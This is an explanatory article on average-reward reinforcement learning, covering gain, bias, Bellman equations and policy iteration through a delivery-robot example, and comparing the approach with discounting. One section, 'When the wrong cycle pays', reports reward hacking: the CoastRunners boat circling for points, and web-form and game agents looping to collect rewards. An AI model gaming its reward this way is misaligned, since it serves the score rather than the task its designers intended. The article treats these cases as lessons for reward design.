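# Average reward in continuing reinforcement learning, where repeating a cycle is the task

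## What is a continuing task, and when is repetition the point of it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and everything the agent interacts with is called the environment. Many of the best-known results concern tasks that end, such as a game of Go, but many practical tasks continue for as long as the machine runs. For example, an office robot delivers parcels, a cleaning robot sweeps the floor, and a controller assigns customers to servers. Doing these jobs well means repeating much the same actions.

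The average-reward formulation scores such behaviour by its long-run reward per step. It dates from work on dynamic programming around 1960 and has been less popular than the main alternative, which gives later rewards less weight. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026) report in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* that interest in it has revived, and they consider it particularly useful where the best behaviour passes through the same states repeatedly.

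### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which describe the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. At each time step, the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and gives a reward with expected value r(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities and expected rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

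A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It gives a probability π(a | s) for each action a in each state s. A policy is deterministic if it assigns a single action to each state, and stationary if it does not change over time. Under a fixed stationary policy, the process becomes a Markov chain that moves from s to s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a).

In a common teaching example, customers queue for access to ten servers, and each pays 1, 2, 4 or 8 on admission, depending on priority. At each step the controller's action is to admit or reject the customer at the head of the queue, and each busy server becomes free with probability 0.06. The state is the number of free servers and that customer's priority, and the reward is the payment, or zero after a rejection. A sensible policy admits nearly everyone while many servers are free and keeps the last few for customers who pay more.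 The queue never empties, so the controller keeps returning to the same 44 states.

### Episodic and continuing tasks

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, divide reinforcement-learning tasks into episodic and continuing ones. In an episodic task, the environment returns to an initial state after each episode, and the agent tries to maximise the total reward within an episode. In a continuing task, the interaction goes on without these resets, and all rewards count. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, give the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature in a data centre.

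Floor sweeping belongs here too, because dirt keeps arriving. The robot covers the rooms, returns to its dock to charge and sets out again. Walking also repeats a stride, and some designers reward the repetition directly. *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2025) treats walking as a problem without a final step and includes reward functions meant to produce a periodic gait. The robot's posture repeats, but its position changes with every stride, so walking returns to an earlier state only if the state leaves out the distance travelled. Wan and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated swimming robot. One of its recorded angles could grow without limit, so the agent kept meeting angles it had never seen. When the researchers wrapped the angles into a single turn, which doesn't change the physics, three of the four algorithms they tested did much better.

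The line between the two categories is partly a matter of choice. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) notes that researchers conventionally model simulated control tasks as episodic, and explains how to convert them into continuing ones. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) does the same for a robot that must reach a goal. Each time the robot arrives, it collects a bonus and jumps back to its starting point, and its score is its average cost per step over endless repetitions. Each route to the goal is now a loop, and the robot can choose between it and any other loop on the map. If the bonus is less than the cost of the trip, the robot does better by circling in a low-cost region and never reaching the goal. If the bonus is very large, a short, higher-cost route can score better than a longer, lower-cost one,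 because the robot collects the bonus more often.

### The delivery example

A small problem illustrates these ideas. It adapts, with new numbers, an example from *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, 1996), an early and detailed study that argued the undiscounted framework suits cyclical tasks better than the discounted one.

A delivery robot starts at Home, the only place where it makes a choice. It can take the printer run, which lasts two steps and earns a reward of 4 on return, or the mailroom run, which lasts five steps and earns a reward of 15 on return. The printer run has one stop along the way and the mailroom run has four, so the process has six states including Home, and nothing in it is random.

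| Run | Rewards, step by step | Total | Steps | Total ÷ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | 0, 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mailroom | 0, 0, 0, 0, 15 | 15 | 5 | 3 |

Each run is a cycle, a sequence of transitions that returns to its starting state. The last column gives the cycle mean, which is the total reward over the cycle divided by its number of steps.

As in this example, an agent that follows a stationary deterministic policy ends up in a cycle whenever the process has finitely many states and no randomness. Under such a policy, each state has exactly one successor, so the agent must eventually revisit a state, and from then on it repeats the same cycle forever. Choosing a policy for the long run therefore means choosing which cycle to end up in.

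### Why the total does not rank endless policies

The natural score for an episodic task is the sum of the rewards. Suppose one robot always takes the printer run and another always takes the mailroom run. The printer robot leads 4 to 0 after two steps. The mailroom robot overtakes it at step 5, falls behind at step 8 (15 to 16), and leads from step 10 onwards. After 1,000 steps, the printer robot has 2,000 and the mailroom robot has 3,000. The sums rank the robots at any fixed stopping time, but the ranking depends on the time chosen. Without a stopping time, both totals grow to infinity, so neither is larger. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) treat such a limit as non-existent and rule out comparisons with it. Rewards that alternate between +1 and −1 also give a total with no limit, because the running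 sum alternates between 1 and 0.

Two remedies are in common use. Discounting, which David Blackwell took up in 1962 to deal with exactly this difficulty, multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay. The score of a policy from state s becomes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first action. If no reward exceeds some size R, this sum cannot exceed R / (1 − γ), however long the task goes on.

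Sometimes γ describes a real feature of the problem. When money can earn interest, money received later is worth less, and Dewanto and Gallagher point out that (1 − γ)/γ is then the interest rate. They also describe processes that may stop at any step with probability 1 − γ for reasons outside the agent's control, such as an engine failure. The discounted sum then equals the expected undiscounted total reward until the process stops. With γ = 0.99, the process lasts 100 steps on average. If neither interpretation applies, as with a robot whose hundredth delivery matters as much as its first, the designer has to choose γ.

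The other remedy is averaging, which Ronald Howard examined in 1960. Take the expected total over the first T steps, divide it by T, and let T grow:

lim (1/T) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}] as T → ∞

In a process with finitely many states and bounded rewards, this limit exists and is finite for every stationary policy. It is the policy's gain, and for a policy that ends in a cycle it equals the cycle mean: 2 for the printer robot and 3 for the mailroom robot. Any finite stretch of good or bad luck disappears from it, since a single reward of a million divided by an ever larger T shrinks to nothing. (A second quantity, the bias, keeps account of such temporary differences.)

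### Which states a policy comes back to

Averages over an endless run depend only on the states the agent keeps visiting. A state is recurrent under a policy if the agent, once there, is certain to return to it. It is transient if there is some chance that the agent never comes back, in which case the number of visits is finite. Under the policy of always taking the printer run, Home and the printer stop are recurrent and the four stops of the mailroom run are transient. A robot switched on halfway to the mailroom finishes that run, goes Home and never visits the mailroom again. Whether a state is recurrent or transient can change with the policy. If the robot always takes the mailroom run instead, the printer stop is the transient one.

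A recurrent class is a set of states that can all reach one another under a policy and that the agent cannot leave. Average-reward theory classifies decision processes by the kinds of recurrent classes their policies can produce.

| Type of process | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unichain | Every stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states besides | The delivery example, where any choice brings the robot Home within five steps |
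| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second | The delivery example with an extra "wait" action at Home and at the printer |
| Weakly communicating | One set of states communicates and has no exit; every other state is transient under all policies | The delivery example plus a packing crate that the robot leaves once and cannot re-enter |

The original delivery example meets all three conditions. Adding the wait action keeps the process communicating but makes it no longer unichain. A policy of waiting wherever possible has two recurrent classes, Home alone and the printer stop alone, so where the robot stays depends on where it starts. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) explains that the unichain condition restricts every policy, including bad ones, whereas the communicating condition requires only that some suitable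 policy exist, which is much easier to satisfy. Unichain and communicating processes are all weakly communicating.

*On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a simple test for whether a finite process is communicating. The agent picks actions at random, with every action in every state having some chance of being picked. The process is communicating exactly when the resulting chain has a single recurrent class and no transient states. A delivery robot that tosses a coin at Home passes the test because it keeps returning to all six states.

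The weakly communicating condition makes the best achievable average reward the same from every starting state. Wherever the agent begins, it can reach the best part of the process in finite time, and the rewards it collects on the way don't affect the long-run average. Without the condition, an early mistake may be permanent. Wan and colleagues cite Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that cannot stand up again after a fall. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good policy in such a process, because the agent may have to fall to learn what falling does. For their own tests without resets, they widened the range of another robot's leg joints so that it could right itself.

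### When the wrong cycle pays

The mailroom run gives no reward on four of its five steps, so a robot that learns by trial and error gets little guidance. Its designer may want to add hints to the reward, a practice known as reward shaping. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 4 each time the robot leaves Home, to get it moving. The printer run now earns 8 in two steps, an average of 4, and the mailroom run earns 19 in five steps, an average of 3.8. The bonus has given the worse cycle the higher average. Any departure bonus above 10/3 has this effect, because the robot leaves Home more often on the shorter run.

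Russell and Norvig (1995) warned of this kind of mistake in *Artificial Intelligence*, where they noted that a cleaning agent scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up may bring in a load of dirt every morning and clean it up. The best-known actual case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), about an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the race. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy to going in circles, although the points came from the game itself, not from the researchers.

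The same problem appears in recent work on language and vision models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for each field it fills in on a web form learns to fill in fields repeatedly and never submits the form. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out that an image-inspecting agent rewarded for accumulated progress is rewarded again at every step for merely keeping a result.

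One response is to penalise repetition itself. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained agents on the opening of the video game Pokémon Red, where agents could collect small movement bonuses by pacing between two tiles. They subtracted reward when an agent visited a tile more than three times in an episode, subtracted more after five visits, and added detectors for repeated actions and positions. The share of episodes with heavy looping fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. This penalty suits a game in which the player should move on. A delivery robot's task has no episodes, so the visit counts would never reset, and the robot passes through Home at the end of every run. Every stop on its route would soon exceed the limit, on the mailroom run as much as on the printer run, and the penalty would push the robot towards places it has no reason to visit. The designer needs a way to stop rewarding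 the wrong cycle without also penalising the right one.

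## What do gain and bias measure?

Gain is the reward a policy earns per step in the long run. Bias measures how much more or less the agent collects in total than it would at that rate, because of the state it starts in. For example, two delivery robots always choose the mailroom run. One starts at Home, and the other starts at the last stop, one step away from the reward of 15. Both have a gain of 3. The robot that starts at the last stop is 15 ahead after each of the first four steps and level after the fifth, and this pattern repeats. Its lead averages 12. Because the lead never exceeds 15, it has no effect on the long-run average, so it affects the bias but not the gain.

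### Gain as an average over states

The limit that defines the gain can also be written as a sum over states. Let d(s) be the long-run fraction of steps that the agent spends in state s. These fractions form the policy's stationary distribution, and

g = Σₛ d(s) r_π(s)

where r_π(s) is the expected reward for the policy's action in s. A robot on endless mailroom runs spends a fifth of its time in each of five states, and one of them pays 15, so the gain is 15/5 = 3. A review of the field, *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020), describes the gain as the reward per step of a system in its steady state.

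A robot on a fixed cycle never settles into a steady state in the ordinary sense. If it leaves Home at step 0 on printer runs, it is at Home on every even step and away on every odd one, so the probability of finding it there alternates between 1 and 0. The average of those probabilities over time converges to 1/2. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) defines the long-run fractions as limits of such averages, called Cesàro limits, which exist for every stationary policy in a finite process.

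### Gain as reward per return

The gain also follows from what happens between one visit to a recurrent state and the next:

g = (expected reward between visits) / (expected number of steps between visits)

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at Home to choose its run. A run earns (4 + 15)/2 = 9.5 on average and takes (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 steps on average, so the gain is 9.5/3.5 = 19/7, or about 2.71. Averaging the two cycle means gives 2.5, which is too low because the robot spends five of every seven steps on mailroom runs. *Reinforcement Learning algorithms for regret minimization in structured Markov Decision Processes* (2016) warns against this mistake in estimating a policy's gain from data and recommends estimating the expected reward and the expected duration separately, then dividing the reward by the duration.

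The formula comes from the renewal-reward theorem in probability theory. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that, by the Markov property, the process has the same distribution after every visit to a given state. The stretches between visits are therefore independent samples from one distribution, and their average reward and average length both converge. Any recurrent state can serve as the marker. On average, the coin-tossing robot reaches the printer once every seven steps and collects a reward of 19 between visits, which again gives 19/7.

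The same ratio works when steps take different amounts of time. *Digital Twin Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Admission Control* (2023) applies it to a network controller that acts whenever an event occurs. The controller's reward per unit of time is its expected reward per cycle divided by the cycle's expected duration.

### The highest cycle mean

A robot that strictly alternates between the two runs also collects 19 every seven steps. Mixing runs can't beat the better one, because the result is an average of the two cycle means, weighted by the time spent on each. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the general version. A cycle that passes through some state more than once can be split into simple cycles, which don't repeat a state, and at least one of these has a mean at least as high as the original cycle's. So in a deterministic process,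 the best gain from a given start is the highest mean among the simple cycles the agent can reach. In the delivery example, the mailroom run has the highest mean, so g* = 3.

In 1978, Richard Karp published an efficient method for finding that cycle without listing every cycle, which would be impractical in a large process. According to *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Deterministic MDPs* (2013), the method's running time is proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions.

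### When the gain depends on the starting state

A policy with more than one recurrent class can have different gains from different starting states. For example, the robot might have a "wait" action at the printer with zero reward, and a policy that waits there and takes the mailroom run from Home. This policy's gain is 0 from the printer and 3 from everywhere else. The best achievable gain is still 3 from every state, because a better policy would leave the printer.

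The best achievable gain itself depends on the start only if some moves are irreversible. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give the example of a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb again. Suppose the delivery robot could slide from Home down a one-way chute into a basement, where the best cycle has a mean of 1. Then g* is 3 upstairs and 1 in the basement. The theory handles such cases with a pair of equations, solved in order. The one for the gain is

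g*(s) = maxₐ E[g*(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. Only actions that attain this maximum, and so preserve the best achievable gain, remain available when the agent considers rewards. The chute fails the test even if it pays a million on the way down. In a weakly communicating process g* is the same everywhere, so every action passes and the remaining equation is enough.

### Bias

The bias of a policy at state s is the expected total of its rewards after subtracting the gain from each:

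h(s) = E[(r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + …]

For the mailroom policy starting at Home, the terms are −3, −3, −3, −3, +12, repeating. The running total cycles through −3, −6, −9, −12, 0 forever, so it has no ordinary limit. Yu and Heidt use the standard definition, which again takes a Cesàro limit, here the long-run average of the running totals. That average is −6 at Home. From the last stop of the run, the running total cycles through 12, 9, 6, 3, 0, with an average of 6. The difference of 12 is the average lead of the robot that starts at the last stop over the one that starts at Home. If a policy's visits to states do not follow a fixed period, the running totals converge and the extra averaging does not change the result.

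The 2020 review gives several interpretations of the bias. On a graph of expected total reward against time, the total oscillates around or approaches the straight line gT + h(s), so the gain is the slope and the bias is the intercept. For the robot leaving Home, this line is 3T − 6. The bias is also the difference in total reward between starting at s and starting at a state drawn at random from the stationary distribution. In a task that ends, the agent can be treated as staying forever in a final state that gives no reward. The gain is then 0, and the bias is the expected total reward before the end.

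### The Bellman equation

Calculating the bias from an infinite sum is awkward, but its values at neighbouring states are related in a simple way. From state s, the agent collects one reward, which differs from g by some amount, and then carries on from s′. For a fixed policy this gives

h(s) + g = r_π(s) + E[h(s′)]

If the agent instead picks the best action in every state, and the best gain is the same from every start, the result is the average-reward Bellman optimality equation:

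h(s) + g* = maxₐ [r(s, a) + E[h(s′)]]

The delivery example is small enough to solve by hand. Set h(Home) = 0 and work backwards. At the last stop of the mailroom run, the next reward is 15 and the next state is Home, so h = 15 − g*. Each earlier stop is one unrewarded step further away and has a value lower by g*, which gives 15 − 4g* at the first stop. At the printer, h = 4 − g*. Home has two actions, both with an immediate reward of 0, so its equation is

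g* = max(4 − g*, 15 − 4g*)

If the printer run were the better choice, g* would be 2. But the mailroom term would then be 7, which is larger and contradicts the assumption. If the mailroom run is the better choice, g* = 3, the printer term is 1, and the equation holds. The four mailroom-run states have values 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the printer has value 1.

These values let us calculate how much reward a wrong action loses. Starting a mailroom run gives 0 − 3 + 3 = 0, which equals h(Home). Starting a printer run gives 0 − 3 + 1 = −2. A single printer run therefore loses 2 units of reward, even if the robot acts optimally afterward. The run earns 4 over two steps, while the best policy would earn 6 in that time at its long-run rate. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) calls this loss the Bellman gap. It is zero for the best action and never negative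 in a communicating process.

Any policy that picks a maximising action in every state achieves the best gain, but *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) points out that a policy can achieve the best gain without doing so. Suppose the robot can wait at the printer, leaves with probability 1/10 at each step, and then takes mailroom runs forever. Its gain is still 3 from every state. But it waits nine times on average and loses 3 in reward each time, so on average it ends up 27 behind a robot that leaves at once.

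### Howard's policy iteration

Policy iteration, Ronald Howard's 1960 method for solving the equation, calculates the gain and bias of the current policy, then switches each state to the action that looks best under those values. It repeats these two steps until no switch brings an improvement.

If the delivery robot starts with the printer run and h(Home) = 0, the gain is 2 and the first mailroom stop has the value 15 − 4·2 = 7. At Home, the printer run gives 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 and the mailroom run gives 0 − 2 + 7 = 5, so the policy switches to the mailroom run. Dividing the improvement of 5 by the five steps of the new cycle gives 1, which is the increase in gain from 2 to 3. On the next round, the printer run gives −2, so the method stops.

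Two rounds suffice here, but Howard's method can need far more. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, constructed deterministic processes in which the method works through an enormous series of cycles, each slightly better than the last, in the order of binary counting. In their version with 880 states, the method is still below half the best gain after more than six million rounds, even though no state has more than four actions and the agent can get from any state to any other. Their result disproved a conjecture that the number of rounds never exceeds the number of state-action pairs. The method is slow on these processes because it changes the actions in all the states at once. Zhong and Ye proved that a variant that changes only the action with the largest improvement in each round needs a number of rounds that grows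 at most polynomially with the size of the process.

### Why the bias has a free constant

Adding 10 to every value of h adds 10 to both sides of the Bellman equation, so the equation still holds. Six states give six equations with seven unknowns, the six values of h and the gain. *Efficient Strategy Iteration for Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that the equations for a fixed policy determine the gain but not the bias. The 2020 review compares the bias to potential energy in physics, where the zero point is also arbitrary and only differences matter.

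There are two common ways to choose the constant. One is to set the value of a reference state to zero, as with Home above. For a deterministic process, *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) then finds the value of any other state by subtracting the gain from every reward and adding up the remainders on the way to the reference state. From the second mailroom stop, the three remaining steps have a total reward of 15 and the gain over those steps is 9, so h = 15 − 9 = 6.

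The other way is to centre the bias by subtracting its average under the stationary distribution, which makes the new average zero. A robot whose starting state is drawn from that distribution earns g in expectation on every step, so on average it has no advantage or disadvantage. Defining bias by running totals gives the centred version. For the mailroom policy, the average of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 is 6, so centring subtracts 6 from every state's bias. The average leaves out the printer because the policy never returns there.

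| State | h with Home set to 0 | h centred |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | −6 |
| Mailroom run, 1st stop | 3 | −3 |
| Mailroom run, 2nd stop | 6 | 0 |
| Mailroom run, 3rd stop | 9 | 3 |
| Mailroom run, 4th stop | 12 | 6 |
| Printer | 1 | −5 |

In a unichain process, the Bellman equation determines h up to an additive constant. In other processes, the solutions can differ in more ways. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022) gives an example with two states. In each, the agent can stay and earn 0, or move to the other and earn −1. The best gain is 0, and the Bellman equation holds whenever the two values of h differ by no more than 1. The equation doesn't restrict the difference further because the best policy can stay in either state. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*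 (2025) explains that, in weakly communicating processes, solutions can grow without bound only by adding the same constant to every state's value.

Because only differences in h matter, researchers often summarise the bias of the best policy by its span, the highest value minus the lowest. In the delivery example it is 12. When the span is large, a bad position can take a lot of reward to make up for, which makes learning harder. Zurek and Chen studied a learner that can sample the outcome of any action in any state, with rewards between 0 and 1. They showed that, apart from a logarithmic factor, a number of samples per state-action pair proportional to H/ε², where H is the span plus 1, is enough to come within ε of the best gain and is necessary in the worst case.

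The span also limits the damage from a slightly wrong model. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) let an adversary move up to a fraction σ of each transition's probability to other next states. The best average reward an agent can guarantee then falls by at most σ times the span, or by at most σ if the span is less than 1.

### Gain and bias inside discounted values

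Discounting and averaging give different scores, but David Blackwell showed in 1962 how they are related. The discounted value of a policy from state s is

v_γ(s) = g/(1 − γ) + h(s) + e_γ(s)

where the error e_γ(s) goes to zero as γ approaches 1. This is the start of a Laurent series, an expansion that includes a term that grows without limit as γ nears 1. To see where it comes from, split each reward into g and r − g. The discounted sum of a constant g is g/(1 − γ). The rest is a discounted sum of the terms that make up the bias, and as the discounting fades it approaches the bias itself.

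*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the expansion with three states visited repeatedly in the order A, B, C. The step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other steps give 0, so the gain is 1.

| γ | g/(1 − γ) | Discounted values at A, B, C | The same values minus g/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
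| 0.99 | 100 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |
| Bias | | | 1, −1, 0 |

As γ rises, the discounted values grow rapidly, while the differences between states hardly change. At γ = 0.99, about 100 of the 101 units at A are common to all three states and have no bearing on which action is best. (Reward centering, the technique in the paper's title, removes the common part by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from each reward.)

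The expansion works only with the centred bias. For the delivery robot at Home with γ = 0.99, it gives 3/0.01 − 6 = 294 for the mailroom policy and 2/0.01 − 1 = 199 for the printer policy. The exact discounted values are 294.0 and 199.0 to one decimal place. If h(Home) were set to 0, the mailroom estimate would be 6 too high.

### Two policies with the same gain

When γ is close to 1, the term g/(1 − γ) dominates, so a policy with a higher gain has a higher discounted value. If two policies have the same gain, the one with the higher bias has the higher discounted value. A policy is gain-optimal if no other policy has a higher gain from any state. It is bias-optimal if it is gain-optimal and no other gain-optimal policy has a higher bias from any state. Comparing biases requires the centred bias of each policy, because setting a reference state to zero in both would erase any difference at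 that state.

Mahadevan's 1996 study illustrates the distinction between gain and bias with a three-state process in which the agent has a choice only in state A. Going from A to B gives a reward of 2, and returning gives 0. Going from A to C gives 0, and returning gives 2. Both cycles average a reward of 1 per step, so both policies are gain-optimal.

| Policy at A | Rewards from A | Running total minus gain | Gain | Bias at A |
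|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1 | 0.5 |
| Go to C | 0, 2, 0, 2, … | −1, 0, −1, 0, … | 1 | −0.5 |

An agent that goes to B receives its reward at the start of each cycle instead of at the end. Compared with an agent that goes to C, its total reward is 2 higher after every odd step and equal after every even step, so its average lead is 1. Discounting also favors B for every γ below 1. The value at A is 2/(1 − γ²) via B and 2γ/(1 − γ²) via C, and the difference, 2/(1 + γ), approaches 1 as γ approaches 1.

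Howard's policy iteration can miss this. Suppose it starts with the policy of going to C and sets h(A) = 0. Then h(C) = 2 − 1 = 1 and h(B) = 0 − 1 = −1. At A, going to C gives 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, and going to B gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The two actions tie, so the method keeps the current one and stops at the policy with the lower bias. Going to B would raise the bias of every state by 1, but the method computes h only up to a constant, so it can't detect a difference that is the same in every state. Zhong and Ye prove a related result for deterministic processes. If a round of policy iteration leaves a state's gain unchanged, the cycle the agent then reaches from that state was already a cycle under the old policy. The method may redirect a state from one existing cycle to another with the same mean, but it creates a new cycle only if that raises the gain of the states on it. The cycle through B would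 be new and its mean is no higher, so the method never forms it.

Value iteration, the other classical method, can miss it too. It starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly replaces each value with the maximum over actions of r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]. In the first sweep, going from A to B gives 2 and going to C gives 0. The same sweep sets the value of B to 0 and the value of C to 2, so in the second sweep both actions at A give 2. They tie in every later sweep as well, so the final choice depends on how the program breaks ties.

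Finding a bias-optimal policy takes one more equation. In the standard version, described by Yu and Heidt, the agent solves another average-reward problem, with reward −h*(s) in state s and only the tied actions available. Here h* is the highest centred bias any gain-optimal policy can achieve from each state, which is 0.5 at A, −0.5 at B and 1.5 at C. On the cycle through B, −h* averages 0. On the cycle through C it averages −1, so the cycle through B is better. The test works because a policy's own centred bias averages zero over the states it keeps visiting. If h* averages 1 along a cycle, the policy that follows it must have a centred bias 1 below h*.

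Choosing the wrong gain-optimal policy can lose much more reward than in Mahadevan's example. Yu and Heidt constructed a process in which two gain-optimal policies take different routes to the same final state, and the longer route can earn more total reward than the shorter one by an arbitrarily large amount. In their experiments, a learning algorithm designed to achieve high bias consistently earned more early on than one designed only for gain. How much this matters depends on the task. For a robot that will run for years, a single lost delivery is negligible, but an early loss as large as a year's earnings is not.

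Arthur Veinott gave a policy-iteration method for finding bias-optimal policies in 1966. In 1969 he placed gain and bias optimality first in an infinite sequence of increasingly strict criteria, where each later criterion takes in another term of the Laurent expansion. A policy that meets all of them is Blackwell-optimal, meaning it has the highest discounted value from every state for all discount factors close enough to 1.

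## Is discounting unsuited to continuing control?

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms discount future rewards, even in tasks that never end. Naik and colleagues object to this practice in control, which means learning how to act rather than predicting how well a fixed policy will do. Richard Sutton, a co-author of the paper, had made a similar case with Andrew Barto in section 10.4 of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). The objection applies to agents that cannot represent every possible policy, which include nearly all agents that use neural networks.

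### Why there may be no best policy

A policy is discounted-optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. If each of two policies has a higher value than the other in some states, neither counts as better, so this definition gives only a partial order of policies.

This does no harm in a small problem. An agent with a table that lists a separate action for each state can represent every policy, and Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy is then best in every state. Large problems require function approximation, in which the agent calculates its actions or values from a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Because many states share these parameters, the agent may be unable to represent the policy that is best in every state.

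For example, suppose a robot shuttles between two junctions, A and B, that look the same to its camera. Whichever way it turns, it reaches the other junction one step later. Turning left earns a reward of 10 at A and 0 at B. Turning right earns 0 at A and 9.5 at B. The robot should turn left at A and right at B, but it can't tell the junctions apart, so it has to follow the same rule at both. With γ = 0.9, its two deterministic policies compare as follows.

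| Policy | Discounted value at A | Discounted value at B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 52.6 | 47.4 | 5 |
| Always right | 45.0 | 50.0 | 4.75 |

Always turning left is better at A, and always turning right is better at B. Turning at random doesn't help, because turning left more often raises the robot's value at A and lowers it at B. No policy this robot can represent is best in both states. But each policy has a single gain, and always turning left has the highest.

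Sutton and Barto trace the difficulty to the loss of the policy improvement theorem. With a table, an agent that switches to a higher-valued action in one state never lowers the value of another state, but with function approximation, a change that helps in one state can lower the value of others. When the robot switches from left to right, the value of B rises by 2.6 and the value of A falls by 7.6.

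### Averaging the discounted values

An obvious repair is to average each policy's discounted values into one score. The average needs weights, and the natural ones for a long-running agent are the fractions of time d(s) in the policy's stationary distribution. Call the weighted average V. The discounted values satisfy

v_γ(s) = r_π(s) + γE[v_γ(s′)]

Averaging both sides with the weights d(s) gives

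V = Σₛ d(s) r_π(s) + γ Σₛ d(s) E[v_γ(s′)]

The first sum is the gain. In the second, the next state s′ has the same distribution as s, because d is the stationary distribution, so the sum is V again. Therefore V = g + γV, and

V = g/(1 − γ)

In the junction example, the robot spends half its time at each junction. The average for turning left is (52.6 + 47.4)/2 = 50, which is 5/0.1, and the average for turning right is 47.5, which is 4.75/0.1. A different γ would multiply both averages by the same number, so discounting has no effect on which policy ranks higher under this objective.

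This is because, if the agent's starting state comes from the stationary distribution, its expected reward is g on every step, and discounting a constant only rescales it. Naik and colleagues point out that the same holds for any discounting scheme whose weights depend only on the delay and have a finite sum. The result does not hold for hyperbolic discounting, whose weights shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite.

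### Why the discount factor still matters to a greedy agent

Common discounted algorithms do not maximise the gain for every value of γ. Q-learning, for instance, estimates the discounted value of each action and mostly acts greedily, which means picking the action with the highest estimate in the current state. The results of acting greedily depend on γ.

In the delivery example, the robot chooses between runs only at Home. Printer runs pay 4 on every second step and mailroom runs pay 15 on every fifth, so the discounted values at Home are

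printer: 4γ + 4γ³ + 4γ⁵ + … = 4γ/(1 − γ²)

mailroom: 15γ⁴ + 15γ⁹ + 15γ¹⁴ + … = 15γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

Setting the two values equal and simplifying gives 11γ⁵ − 15γ³ + 4 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.788. The printer run has the higher value when γ is below this, and the mailroom run does when γ is above it.

| γ | Printer, value at Home | Mailroom, value at Home | Printer, weighted average | Mailroom, weighted average |
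|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 0.97 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 5.49 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 8.89 | 9.14 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 18.95 | 24.03 | 20 | 30 |

The weighted averages are higher for the mailroom run, by a ratio of 3 to 2 at every γ. They include the values at the run's four stops, where the robot spends most of its time and the reward of 15 is closer. A greedy robot compares only the values at Home, where that reward is five steps away. With γ = 0.7 it takes printer runs forever and earns a third less than it could. Naik and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a two-choice process in which one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives a reward of 2 after five steps.

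### Scoring policies from the starting state

One reply to the partial-order argument is to weight each state's discounted value by the probability that the agent starts there. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) defines performance this way. This weighting gives every policy a single number, so it makes discounted reinforcement learning an optimisation problem, contrary to the title of the 2019 paper.

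Naik and colleagues considered and rejected this objective because it gives too much weight to the early part of the agent's life. In a continuing task, the agent may never return to its starting state, or even to a similar one. Suppose the robot in the junction example starts at B with γ = 0.9. Turning right scores higher on this objective, 50.0 to 47.4, because its first reward arrives immediately. But after 39 steps both policies have collected a total reward of 190, and from then on the left-turning robot is always ahead, by a growing margin.

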